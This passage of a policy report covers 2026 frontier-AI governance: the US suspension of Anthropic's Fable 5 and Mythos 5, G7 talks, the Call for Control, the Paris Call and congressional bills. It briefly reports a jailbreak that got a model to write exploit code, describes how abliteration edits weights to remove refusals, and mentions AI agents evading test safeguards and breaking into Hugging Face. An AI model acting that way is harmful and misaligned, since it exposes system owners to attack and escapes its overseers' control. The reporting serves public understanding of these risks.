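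The Washington Times (2026) also lists Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among the reported opponents, and OpenAI as a supporter. The draft would have given the government more time to examine models. Companies reportedly feared that this could delay their products or keep them from sharing models with allied countries that run their own safety tests. The length of an American review therefore also mattered to Britain's AI Security Institute.

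Trump gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary system, which would work as follows:

1. Officials measure a model's hacking ability with classified tests, and the director of the NSA decides whether it counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it gives the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose partners for early access, so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

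The order's period for government review lasts at most 30 days and ends when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Mitchell summarises this less precisely as 30 days of government review before release. Companies can decline to take part. Trump stated that nothing in this part of the order authorised a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

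Much of the rest of the order is about cyber defence. Agencies had 30 days to start improving the security of government computers. They also had to set up a clearinghouse where officials, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. Rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities were to get easier access to security tools, including the covered models where appropriate.

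Biden's 2023 order required developers to report on several kinds of dangerous model but gave officials no access to the models. Trump's order could give them access, but only if the company agrees, and whether a model is covered depends only on its cyber capabilities. A model that could guide someone through making a pathogen would not be covered if it was poor at hacking, although CAISI, the US testing centre, could still examine it under its own voluntary agreements.

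The legal news site Mondaq calls the order a "notable departure" for an administration that had resisted anything that might impede AI. The order changed the administration's practice more than its principles, since Trump still promised not to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The voluntary framework was due by 1 August, one day before the European Commission's powers over frontier developers took effect.

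### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few Glasswing partners received it. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

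Late in the afternoon of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. The letter required the company to get an export licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. On its face, it also covered the British officials who had just tested Fable. Kirton incorrectly describes the measure as an executive order that Trump signed.

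The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way to "jailbreak" Fable, or get around its safeguards. Using their prompts, they got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Officials feared that hostile states or criminals could do the same.

Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. If so, the order kept very little from a foreign attacker. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the government did not publicly argue against it. Just Security noted that the government had published neither the order nor the reason for it.

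The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, in the United States as well as abroad. Anthropic's older models kept working. But the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that companies whose software called Fable automatically had to find and change every such connection.

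### Was using Fable an export?

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Cyber Security News. The act lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The letter also cited a rule that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will use a product. Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls on a particular frontier model.

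Export law covers goods and technology that leave the country. It also covers "deemed exports", where a company reveals controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, for example by showing an engineer a chip design. Someone who uses Fable sees only its answers, while the model stays on a server. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that a company releases each answer to the user, but that Lutnick's letter controlled the models, not particular answers. The department might have had a better case if it had added the models to its list of controlled items.

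Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority "plausible" but the facts "murky". Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe model. It wanted a law with a transparent and fair procedure based on technical facts, and argued that a narrow jailbreak was a poor reason for a recall. It said that standard would stop almost every developer from releasing a new frontier model, because nobody knows how to make one completely resistant to jailbreaks.

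### How access returned

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who could use the models |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | The public (Fable 5) and a small group of partners (Mythos 5) |
| 12 June | Commerce Department requires licences for foreigners | Nobody, after Anthropic switches them off |
| 26 June | Department exempts listed organisations | More than 100 US companies and agencies (Mythos 5) |
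| 30 June | Lutnick withdraws the licence requirement | No change until the next day |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 | Fable users worldwide |

Tech Policy Press reported that the exemption of 26 June also covered the foreign employees of the listed organisations and of Anthropic. On 30 June Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models, including for deemed exports, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Not all foreign partners in Glasswing got Mythos back as soon as the legal restriction ended. Anthropic was still working with the government that day to extend access to more partners at home and abroad.

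Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic said the classifier stopped the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, and that CAISI's researchers judged both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. This inconvenienced customers and was a small example of safety conflicting with competitiveness.

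Anthropic also promised to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could bring the restrictions back if the company broke these promises or circumstances changed (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). By then, OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Its head, Sam Altman, said this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal".

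Cooperation under Trump's executive order was formally voluntary, but after June developers had more reason to comply. The administration had reportedly asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and the company had resisted. Other developers could see that the government might use export controls if they refused a request.

### The allies' reactions

On the way to Evian, Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said the cut-off showed the need to "build out and diversify". He told an audience in Dublin that sovereignty required "unhindered access to AI", according to the Associated Press' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). Earlier that month, Canada had announced a plan to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the largest AI companies. Some members of the European Parliament spoke of an American "kill switch" and called for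 AI sovereignty, which the EU was already pursuing through its technology package.

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission president, was more conciliatory. At the summit she praised American efforts to make companies introduce powerful models responsibly, and said that both sides would gain if Europe used the best models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). She may have been polite to a government whose help she needed, but her position also fit EU law, since the AI Act lets the Commission restrict a dangerous model. Europeans could accept that a government may stop a release and still object that the US had done so without warning them.

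Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, told the Associated Press that countries without their own frontier models could find themselves "in an extremely vulnerable position". Building data centres would reduce that vulnerability only slowly, and the quickest remedy in June 2026 was to persuade Washington to make an exception.

### Evian: the talks about access

The leaders met from 15 to 17 June and spent most of their time on the wars in Iran and Ukraine. Three diplomatic sources told Reuters that the leaders had discussed a plan to let "trusted partners" use advanced American models despite the restrictions. One said representatives of several countries had raised the idea with American officials, mainly with Lutnick around the opening dinner. Another said the partners could be countries or companies.

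Trump had also used the phrase "trusted partners" in his order of 2 June, for organisations that receive a model early to protect critical infrastructure. The diplomats at Evian used it more broadly. An ally that wanted trusted status would presumably have to satisfy the US government, though the sources did not describe any criteria.

On the last day the leaders had lunch with the heads of AI companies. The official theme was "Ensuring a safe, rapid and effective deployment of artificial intelligence". The guest list included Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the heads of smaller companies from the other members: Cohere (Canada), Mistral (France), Black Forest Labs (Germany), Domyn (Italy), Sakana AI (Japan) and Synthesia (Britain). Bitter sees the wider guest list as a sign that the other members did not want to depend on the United States. Kirton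 counts the lunch as only the second formal session between G7 leaders and business representatives at a summit, after one with internet executives in 2011.

Amodei and Hassabis called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards for AI, and Altman proposed an international forum for testing, according to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026). The lunch took place behind closed doors, and the account of the coalition proposal comes from two people who spoke anonymously to CNBC. Constantin's headline adds that Canada "said yes". Canadian support would not contradict Carney's wish to diversify, because a country can want both a say in American-led rules and its own supercomputers.

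The proposal's shared rules would spare the companies from meeting different requirements in each country and might make sudden bans less likely. The other governments would get a place in the coalition but would have to accept American leadership, less than a week after the United States had shut them out without notice.

### What the leaders signed

None of these proposals became a commitment. The leaders' joint statement on growth has one paragraph on AI, which gives tasks to officials who mostly work on finance and cybersecurity.

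| Subject | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effects on finance, productivity and jobs | Finance ministers and central bank governors will "further discuss" them with supervisors, financial institutions and tech companies | Signed |
| Cyber risks of frontier models | The G7 Cyber Expert Group will share more information and identify good practice, "as appropriate" | Signed |
| Cybersecurity agencies | Leaders encourage more dialogue through existing groups | Signed |
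| Children's use of AI | Leaders call for default safety settings and ask ministers to assess progress by the end of 2026 | Signed |
| Access for trusted partners | Talks between Lutnick and other delegations | Discussed |
| US-led coalition | Proposal by Amodei and Hassabis | Discussed |
| International testing forum | Proposal by Altman | Discussed |

Five days after the American letter to Anthropic, the G7 leaders also called on all countries to "avoid arbitrary export restrictions". This appears in a passage on energy and other commodities, so it is not a hidden criticism of Washington. A few paragraphs later, the leaders promised to address "the risk of technology leakage", which an American official could cite to support limits on AI exports.

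Bitter writes that the leaders "unanimously agreed" at Evian to share data and to adopt "impartial evaluations" and common standards for assessing AI models. The phrase "impartial evaluations" comes from the leaders' statement on protecting children online, which says that research and policymaking benefit from such evaluations "to objectively evaluate impact on minors' safety". Without that context, the phrase looks like an agreement to have frontier models tested independently. The leaders promised to support research on minors' safety, which would include a study of whether chatbots harm teenagers but not a test of whether a model can attack a power grid.

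The leaders used much stronger language about child safety than about frontier models. They asked companies to make their services "safe-by-design" and said that platforms must detect and remove child sexual abuse material. They called the ban on such material a "non-negotiable principle" in the development of AI. The American resistance to AI safety in G7 texts was therefore selective, since Trump's government accepted firm demands on AI companies when the harm was familiar, already illegal and politically indefensible.

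### What became of the trusted partners scheme

After the summit President Macron said he expected progress within weeks on access to leading American models. The White House had said only that it had "an open line of communication with our allies". Lutnick lifted the restrictions on 30 June, which removed the most urgent reason for the scheme.

An agreement between the US government and one company, Anthropic, restored access. The known conditions in Lutnick's letter cover Anthropic's duties to the US government and include no promise to warn or consult allies before another cut-off. In mid-July Bitter still described the trusted partners programme as a "reported initiative". Later in the year Britain needed weeks of talks with companies and the US government to keep its early access to new models, which suggests that allies still had to negotiate access case by case.

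### Safety or national control?

Kirton concluded in June that the US government "now knows it needs some AI regulation". Good evidence supports this. Trump had cancelled the reporting duty for frontier developers on his first day back in office, and less than 17 months later his government restricted two models because of what people might do with them. It lifted the restrictions once Anthropic had blocked the reported technique. A safety regulator might have done much the same, but would probably have published an explanation.

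The details of the order fit national control of a strategic asset better. The export restriction applied to a Canadian engineer who wanted to protect a power station but not to an American fraudster in Texas. American organisations were the first to get Mythos 5 back. When the restrictions ended, Lutnick said that the government had worked to "analyze and approve" Fable and to "strengthen America's leadership in AI", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, compared the capabilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons, which worry governments both because they are dangerous and because of who has them.

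The focus on foreigners may be partly due to the law Lutnick used. Congress had not passed a law on releasing frontier models, and Trump had just ruled out mandatory licensing under his own order. Export controls were available at once, but they apply to transfers abroad or to foreigners. Officials may also have realised that Anthropic would have to switch the models off for everyone. The limit on GPT-5.6 partly supports this explanation, because Sobhan describes it as restricting access to vetted partners and does not mention nationality.

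The government's quarrel with Anthropic could also have contributed, since officials gave Anthropic an order but made only a request of OpenAI. But Anthropic had reportedly resisted an earlier request, so the order does not prove that officials wanted to punish the company.

The evidence points to a turn towards AI security through American control. Officials worried about foreign attackers and tried to decide who could have the most capable models, but showed much less interest in the other dangers that the G7 governments had listed at Seoul. Trump's order does not mention loss of control, and the dispute over Fable was about hacking. The order and the letter therefore do not show that Washington had returned to the safety agenda of 2023 and 2024.

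In the debate about a federal regulator, Anthropic asked on 30 June for its new arrangements with the government to become "strong regulation" that would apply equally to all frontier developers. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a bipartisan draft from June would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily override some state laws. Illinois went further in July with its law on independent audits, but Congress passed nothing comparable. The Commerce Department could now "approve" a model, in Lutnick's word, although no statute defined what approval required.

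A regulator with published criteria would make it easier to tell whether the government was preventing harm or protecting an American advantage. Developers would know which tests they had to pass and could challenge a decision in court. The other G7 members would gain less, because Congress could write clear safety criteria and still let the department exclude foreigners.

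## September to December 2026: new safety declarations that the United States did not sign

Safety returned to the international agenda in September 2026, three months after the Evian summit. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned that month and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, although he considered current models low-risk. Public attention to AI risk surged, according to *AISN #81* (2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. The surge came soon after that summer's incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

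Over the next seven weeks, governments published three texts about keeping advanced AI under control: a call led by Finland and Norway, a French chair's statement at the G7, and a declaration in Paris that companies could also sign. American officials took part in the two meetings that produced the French texts, but the United States signed neither the Finnish-Norwegian call nor the Paris declaration.

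### The Call for Control

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway published their appeal on 21 September, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) is shorter than 300 words, not counting the names. The leaders wrote that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems, and made three demands:

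1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing", and give qualified outsiders enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get expert advice and trusted evaluations.
3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when a model crosses certain thresholds of capability.

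The word "mandatory" goes beyond anything in the G7's texts, but the leaders addressed the demand to companies. Companies can only impose tests on themselves, so the leaders probably meant that governments should require them, yet none promised to pass a law. The AI Act already requires developers of the largest models to evaluate them, so Germany and the European Commission were asking for something that already applied in the EU, while Canada had no such requirement.

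The idea of thresholds dates from Seoul, but in the new version a crossed threshold would lead to a meeting of governments. For example, if tests showed that a model could copy itself to other computers without help, the institution might call states together within days. The leaders did not say what the states should do next, and they agreed only to "explore" the institution, not to create it.

Canada and Germany were the only G7 countries on the official list of signatories at the launch. Mark Carney signed for Canada and Friedrich Merz for Germany. Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission, which did not commit the EU's member states individually. France, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States were not on the list, though press reports conflicted on whether France had signed.

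The number of countries also varies between reports. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) gives 21 besides the Commission. The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) gives 22 leaders from 20 countries, which matches the names on the list. Finland appears twice on the list because both its president and its prime minister signed, which may explain the extra country in Stanciuc's count.

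Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* pointed out on 23 September that the lack of a French signature did not prove that France opposed the call. Anne Le Hénanff, the minister responsible, had not commented. France probably had no strong objection, since in November it listed the call among the efforts that prepared the way for its own declaration. It may have preferred to lead its own declaration rather than join another.

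Germany's signature is a bigger change, because in November 2023, under a different chancellor, the country had joined France and Italy in opposing binding duties for large models. By September 2026 those duties were EU law, so Merz could call for mandatory testing without increasing the burden on any German company.

### The Security Council and a "technology stability board"

On 23 September the UN Security Council held a meeting on AI. The United States, Britain and France have permanent seats there, as do China and Russia, so it is one of the few places where the governments of the leading American and Chinese developers have to listen to each other. But any of the five can veto a resolution. Governments and companies later wrote in the Paris declaration that the meeting had helped lay the groundwork for cooperation, but they cited no decision from it.

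Canada proposed a technology stability board. The name is similar to that of the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009 after the financial crisis and which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. The Financial Stability Board's members include finance ministries, central banks and regulators, among them those of the United States and China. They look for risks that could spread between countries and agree on standards, which each member then puts into its own law. The board cannot fine a bank or overrule a government, though its members review each other's progress.

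A similar board for AI would be weaker than an institution that could verify what companies do. It might also be easier to create, because the United States already belongs to the Financial Stability Board and has not had to give up control of its banks. But that board only had to coordinate bank regulators, which every large country had before 2009. Canada, Britain and Japan had no regulator for frontier models in 2026, so some members of an AI board would have had no power to carry out what they agreed.

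### The American answer

President Trump opposed slowing down, arguing that it would help China. If American developers are eight months ahead and stop for two months while Chinese developers continue, the lead shrinks to six months. A government that expects the leading country to gain a lasting military or economic advantage will not easily accept a smaller lead.

The argument is strong against a pause that only one country observes. If China paused for the same two months, the American lead would stay the same, so the dispute is over whether anyone could verify that Chinese developers had stopped. This is a reason to work on verification, one of the tasks of the institution that Finland and Norway wanted governments to explore.

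Trump's argument is weaker against what the signatories of the call requested, which was testing, outside evaluation and incident reports, not a pause. Testing before release can delay a product, but a company can continue its research in the meantime. Trump's government evidently accepted some delay when it made the decision itself, since in June it had kept Claude Fable 5 off the market for almost three weeks because of a security problem.

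Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, refused to shield AI companies from liability. Under liability rules, a company may have to pay after its product causes harm, whereas testing rules apply beforehand. The threat of lawsuits gives developers a reason to be careful without requiring officials to decide which tests are enough, so it fits an administration that dislikes regulation. Liability works best for ordinary harms. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose to a patient, the family can identify the company and sue. But after an attack with a pathogen, the victims might never learn which model the attacker used, and the damage could exceed what any company could pay.

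Bessent's refusal left victims' rights unchanged. The EU is not clearly stricter on this point, because the Commission abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025.

The United States also proposed an incident notification system to China. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and broke into the network of a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might take this for a deliberate attack, and an early message from Washington could keep them from retaliating. Two governments can exchange such messages without agreeing on how companies should develop AI, so the proposal is compatible with the position Michael Kratsios took in New Delhi in February, when he rejected global governance of AI altogether. It also shows that the administration took some kinds of AI accident seriously enough to discuss them with its main rival.

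### The G7 ministers on 20 October

The G7's digital ministers met online on 20 October, with all seven countries, the EU and the OECD present. Five guest countries joined the discussion of young people's online safety but not the one on AI security, as 春夏冬 reported. France then published its chair's statement on the security of frontier models.

The statement divides the risks into misuse, with the same examples as in the ministers' May declaration, and a second group covering cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control. The May declaration had not mentioned loss of control, which now returned to a G7 document on AI after more than a year of texts about adoption.

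Ministers also discussed what developers could do to find, assess and reduce risks at every stage, explicitly including before a model reaches the market. They saw a need for coordinated sharing of information about risks and incidents. They looked to existing bodies and frameworks for the practical work, including the international network of testing institutes, standards organisations such as ISO and ETSI, and the Hiroshima reporting framework. Cooperation with developers would be voluntary.

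春夏冬 sees an advantage for Japan in working through existing arrangements, because Japan can bring the Hiroshima process into them unchanged, while a new international body would start with a struggle over who designs and leads it. This may help explain why Japan stayed out of a September call for a new institution but signed a November text that builds on existing frameworks.

The idea of a high-level group, which members discussed but did not adopt, came from a practical problem. The G7 already has four groups that deal with some part of the subject:

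| Group | Who is in it |
|---|---|
| Digital and Technology Working Group | Not specified in the statement; part of the digital ministers' work |
| Cybersecurity Working Group | National cybersecurity agencies |
| Cyber Expert Group | Cyber experts from finance ministries, central banks and other financial authorities |
| Ise-Shima Cyber Group | Part of the foreign ministers' work under the French presidency |

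If a new model suddenly let criminals break into banks and hospitals, all four might discuss it separately. A high-level group could quickly bring them together, and France cited "serious and rapidly evolving" developments as one reason for the group.

Because this was a chair's statement, France could record that the discussion had covered loss of control even if a member would have refused to sign a sentence about it. For example, the statement records that the French presidency recognised the risks of frontier models as "inherently global", while the Paris declaration, three weeks later, uses "we" to express the same view.

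A Canadian or German official who wants the G7 to work on loss of control cannot quote the October statement as something Washington has accepted. The statement's form does not prove that the United States objected, however. France may have chosen that form to get a quick result from an online meeting, and the American officials who were present may have agreed with most of what France wrote.

### The Paris Call, clause by clause

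Macron held his own meeting at the Élysée on 9 November, the first day of the Paris Peace Forum. About 50 people took part, many by video, and they included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft. The meeting produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), an open declaration rather than a G7 text. The Government of the Netherlands also has the full version on its website, as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

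The signatories wanted AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all", putting the word "safe" first again. They still made the economic argument, describing reliable AI as a driver of economic progress and stating their ambition to lay the foundations for "safe adoption".

Governments, researchers and developers committed to a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. The framework should focus on misuse, including in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on the risks of growing autonomy, misalignment and loss of control. The risks named again include nuclear weapons, which the G7 ministers had left off their list in May.

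A common framework, with shared tasks and methods, would make test results from different countries comparable, and a country without its own testers could use them. Without one, if the British institute gave one model 50 hacking tasks and it completed 30% of them, while the French institute gave another model 20 different tasks and it completed 60%, nobody could tell from the results which model was more dangerous. The signatories also agreed to publish their findings in a standard format and to create a public repository for "non-sensitive" findings, but they did not settle who decides what is sensitive.

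The declaration's strongest wording is its promise of "strict compliance" with safety standards, but the promise refers to standards that national authorities have established or recognised. In France, those standards include the duties in the AI Act. Canada had no law on frontier models in November 2026, so a developer there had much less to comply with.

Developers also promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks. They agreed to support tests by independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that already gives Britain's AI Security Institute early access could keep the testing promise without changing anything. The leaders who signed the Finnish and Norwegian call had demanded mandatory tests.

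Developers committed to having fail-safe mechanisms that can shut down a model, including during training and internal use. This is a useful addition because most earlier rules apply only once a company puts a model on the market, and a dangerous system can do harm before then.

The promise covers only operations within the developer's control. Once a model's weights have been published or stolen, the company cannot switch off the copies on other people's computers. Developers also did not promise to use the mechanism at any particular point. In this respect the Paris Call is weaker than the Seoul commitments of 2024, in which companies promised to stop at thresholds they set themselves.

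The developers acknowledged the risk of "abliteration", a technique for making an open model stop refusing requests, and called it important to address. A user compares the model's internal activity when it refuses and when it answers, finds the pattern linked to refusal, and edits the weights to remove it. The signatories also wanted to preserve the benefits of open models for research, innovation and safety, but offered no method for doing both. The text probably had to be this limited for Mistral AI and Hugging Face, which distributes open models, to sign it.

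Developers recognised the importance of internal red-teaming, of monitoring models for emerging capabilities, and of reporting lines that protect their researchers. They are "committed to working on" a governance structure with independent oversight, without a stated deadline. Governments recognised that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. They presented this partly as a way to give companies legal certainty.

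The signatories called rapid alert systems "essential". They wanted governments and companies to share timely information about serious cyber incidents, "AI control incidents" and early signs of serious harm. One such sign might be a model that tries and fails to copy itself during a test. However, the signatories agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help", and their declaration left out the international institution proposed in the September call.

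Governments committed to offering secure and confidential channels to whistleblowers who have reasonable grounds to worry about systemic risks, and to protecting them from legal or professional retaliation. This is one of the clearest promises in the text, because an outsider can check whether a government has opened such a channel. The channels can also bring out information that official reports may miss. For example, an employee may know that a company cut a test short, while the published report records only that the test took place.

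*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticised the declaration for setting no shared limits on risk. The criticism is correct. A shared limit could be a ban on releasing any model that can help a beginner make a nerve agent, with an agreed test for that ability. Governments do need common tests before they can agree on a limit, as Macron's supporters could answer, but ministers at Seoul had also said they needed to learn more first, and by November 2026 they had had two and a half years to do so.

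### Six signatures or nine?

The Prime Minister of Canada listed six governments on the day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch page, which went online the next morning, lists nine, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It gives 9 November as the date for all nine. Stanciuc still reported six on the evening of 10 November.

The company lists differ too. Canada's has ten names and the Dutch one has nine, because the Dutch list omits Sakana AI, the best-known Japanese company to sign. Japan's government, however, appears on the Dutch list but not on Canada's. This mismatch could be a copying error. The French and Dutch versions also call for urgent results on risk management "and verification", while the Canadian version leaves out the last two words. Canada seems to have published its copy about an hour before France did, so it may have used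 an earlier draft.

Germany, Italy and the EU are on neither list.

| G7 member | Call for Control, 21 September | Paris Call, Canadian list of 9 November | Paris Call, Dutch list of 10 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| France | No | Signed | Signed |
| Germany | Signed | No | No |
| Italy | No | No | No |
| Japan | No | No | Signed |
| United Kingdom | No | No | Signed |
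| United States | No | No | No |
| EU | Signed by the Commission's president | No | No |

Canada is the only member that signed both declarations. Germany and the Commission may have stayed out of the Paris Call because they needed more time, since it was still open to new signatures after 9 November. They are unlikely to have rejected it as too strict, because they had signed firmer language on testing in September. Italy's absence from both is harder to explain, especially since the AI Act, which binds Italy, requires more of developers than either text.

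Britain signed the new text after refusing to sign the statement at the 2025 Paris summit. It said it had refused partly because the Paris statement did not deal with hard questions of national security. The new text covers cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, so signing it was consistent with that explanation.

Bessent took part in the discussions on 9 November, but the United States did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta. Macron wrote afterwards that France had obtained commitments "from all" on its three priorities, which is an exaggeration, since the first list of signatories has 20 governments, companies and civil society groups out of some 50 participants.

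Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, although the US government had not. The German company Black Forest Labs and the Italian company Domyn also signed without their governments. The companies' signatures matter more for the shutdown mechanisms and disclosures, which only developers can provide, than for the whistleblower channels, which governments promised to open. An employee in San Francisco benefits from a French channel only if they can safely use it from there.

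France supported the Paris Call on safety while also promoting competitiveness. Within 23 days of putting his name to that call, Macron also put his name to the *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (2026), an appeal for European leadership and competitiveness that the Élysée published on 2 December. On the same day, France announced a public-private initiative for research on sovereign European AI.

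### Three bills in Congress

The US Congress might still pass stricter rules. By 4 December, its members had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals would not override stronger state laws, and none had passed.

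Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the revised FRONTIER Act, which sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That is the kind of licensing Trump had ruled out under his June order.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes furthest in several respects. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. This might cover an agent that broke into a stranger's computer without being instructed to. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow, the kind of slowdown that Trump says would help China. Most of the measures would start after 18 months.

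The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each house, so a vetoed bill would probably fail without substantial Republican support. Bills that have not passed when the old Congress ends in early January lapse, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them.

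### Two presidencies in 2027

The United States takes over the G7 presidency in January 2027 and can then decide whether to pursue the option of a high-level group. In October, France used its chair's statement to get loss of control over AI into a G7 document. The other members will lose that route in 2027, because the United States will write any chair's statement that year.

Britain holds the G20 presidency in the same year and wants to use it to reach an agreement on AI. The G20 includes China and India as well as every G7 country. Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that he would put AI "at the centre" of the presidency and work towards common global principles and standards, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026). *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) and Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*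 report that he offered Britain as an "honest broker". He cited its alliance with the United States, its ties to the EU and its cooperation with China, India and Brazil.

By 30 November the plan was called the Manchester Compact. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that it would call for incident reporting, independent safety checks and the ability for people to intervene in what AI systems do. The government wants this agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the negotiations fail or drag on, Britain could end 2027 without either the agreement or the law.

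Enikos, a Greek news site that cites Politico, describes the compact as very demanding. Britain has to deal with American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies, disagreements at home and a tight timetable. The site's headline uses the phrase "coalition of the willing", which suggests a smaller agreement if the whole G20 cannot reach one. Britain has begun looking for partners. On 12 November it signed a statement with Norway, one of the two countries behind the September call, about sharing experience in testing advanced models and making their international initiatives support each other. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also covers computing power and military AI, and creates no legal obligations.

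Incident reporting is probably the easiest part of the compact for the United States to accept, since the Trump administration has itself proposed a notification system to China. Independent checks will be harder to accept, because under Trump's June order American developers can decline even their own government's tests.

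## Explanations of the split, tested against the record

The United States and Italy signed neither of the open appeals for AI safety that governments published in September and November 2026. Most of the world's frontier AI developers are based in the United States and none are in Italy, so the same motive is unlikely to explain both countries' decisions. The disagreements within the G7 since 2023 have at least six plausible explanations, and each implies something about which governments would have resisted safety rules, and when.

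### Where the companies and computers are

A rule that delays frontier models costs their developers money, and most of those developers are American. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the computing power for AI since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, leaving about 18% for all other countries. When Epoch AI looked at large computing clusters in May 2025, Germany, Japan and France, which used to lead in supercomputing, had only marginal shares. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, writes that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one Indiana site used by Amazon and Anthropic.

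These figures count computing power by location, so a server in Frankfurt adds to Germany's share even if Amazon owns it. Ownership matters too. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

Investment is even more concentrated. The figures below come from Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*. The last column counts only models that Stanford HAI selected as important.

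| Country | Private AI investment in 2025 | Notable models in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $285.9 billion | 50 |
| United Kingdom | $5.9 billion | 1 |
| France | $4.4 billion | 1 |
| Canada | $4.3 billion | 1 |
| Germany | $3.9 billion | Not listed |
| Japan | $1.1 billion | Not listed |
| Italy | Not listed | Not listed |
| China, for comparison | $12.4 billion | 30 |

The United States received 83% of the world's private AI investment. The five other G7 members with available data together received less than 6%.

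If the location of the AI industry decided policy, the United States would resist common rules under any president, the other members would favour them, and a country that gained a promising developer would become less keen on them. France and Germany fit the last prediction, since they opposed binding duties for large models in November 2023, when France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha stood to benefit from lighter rules.

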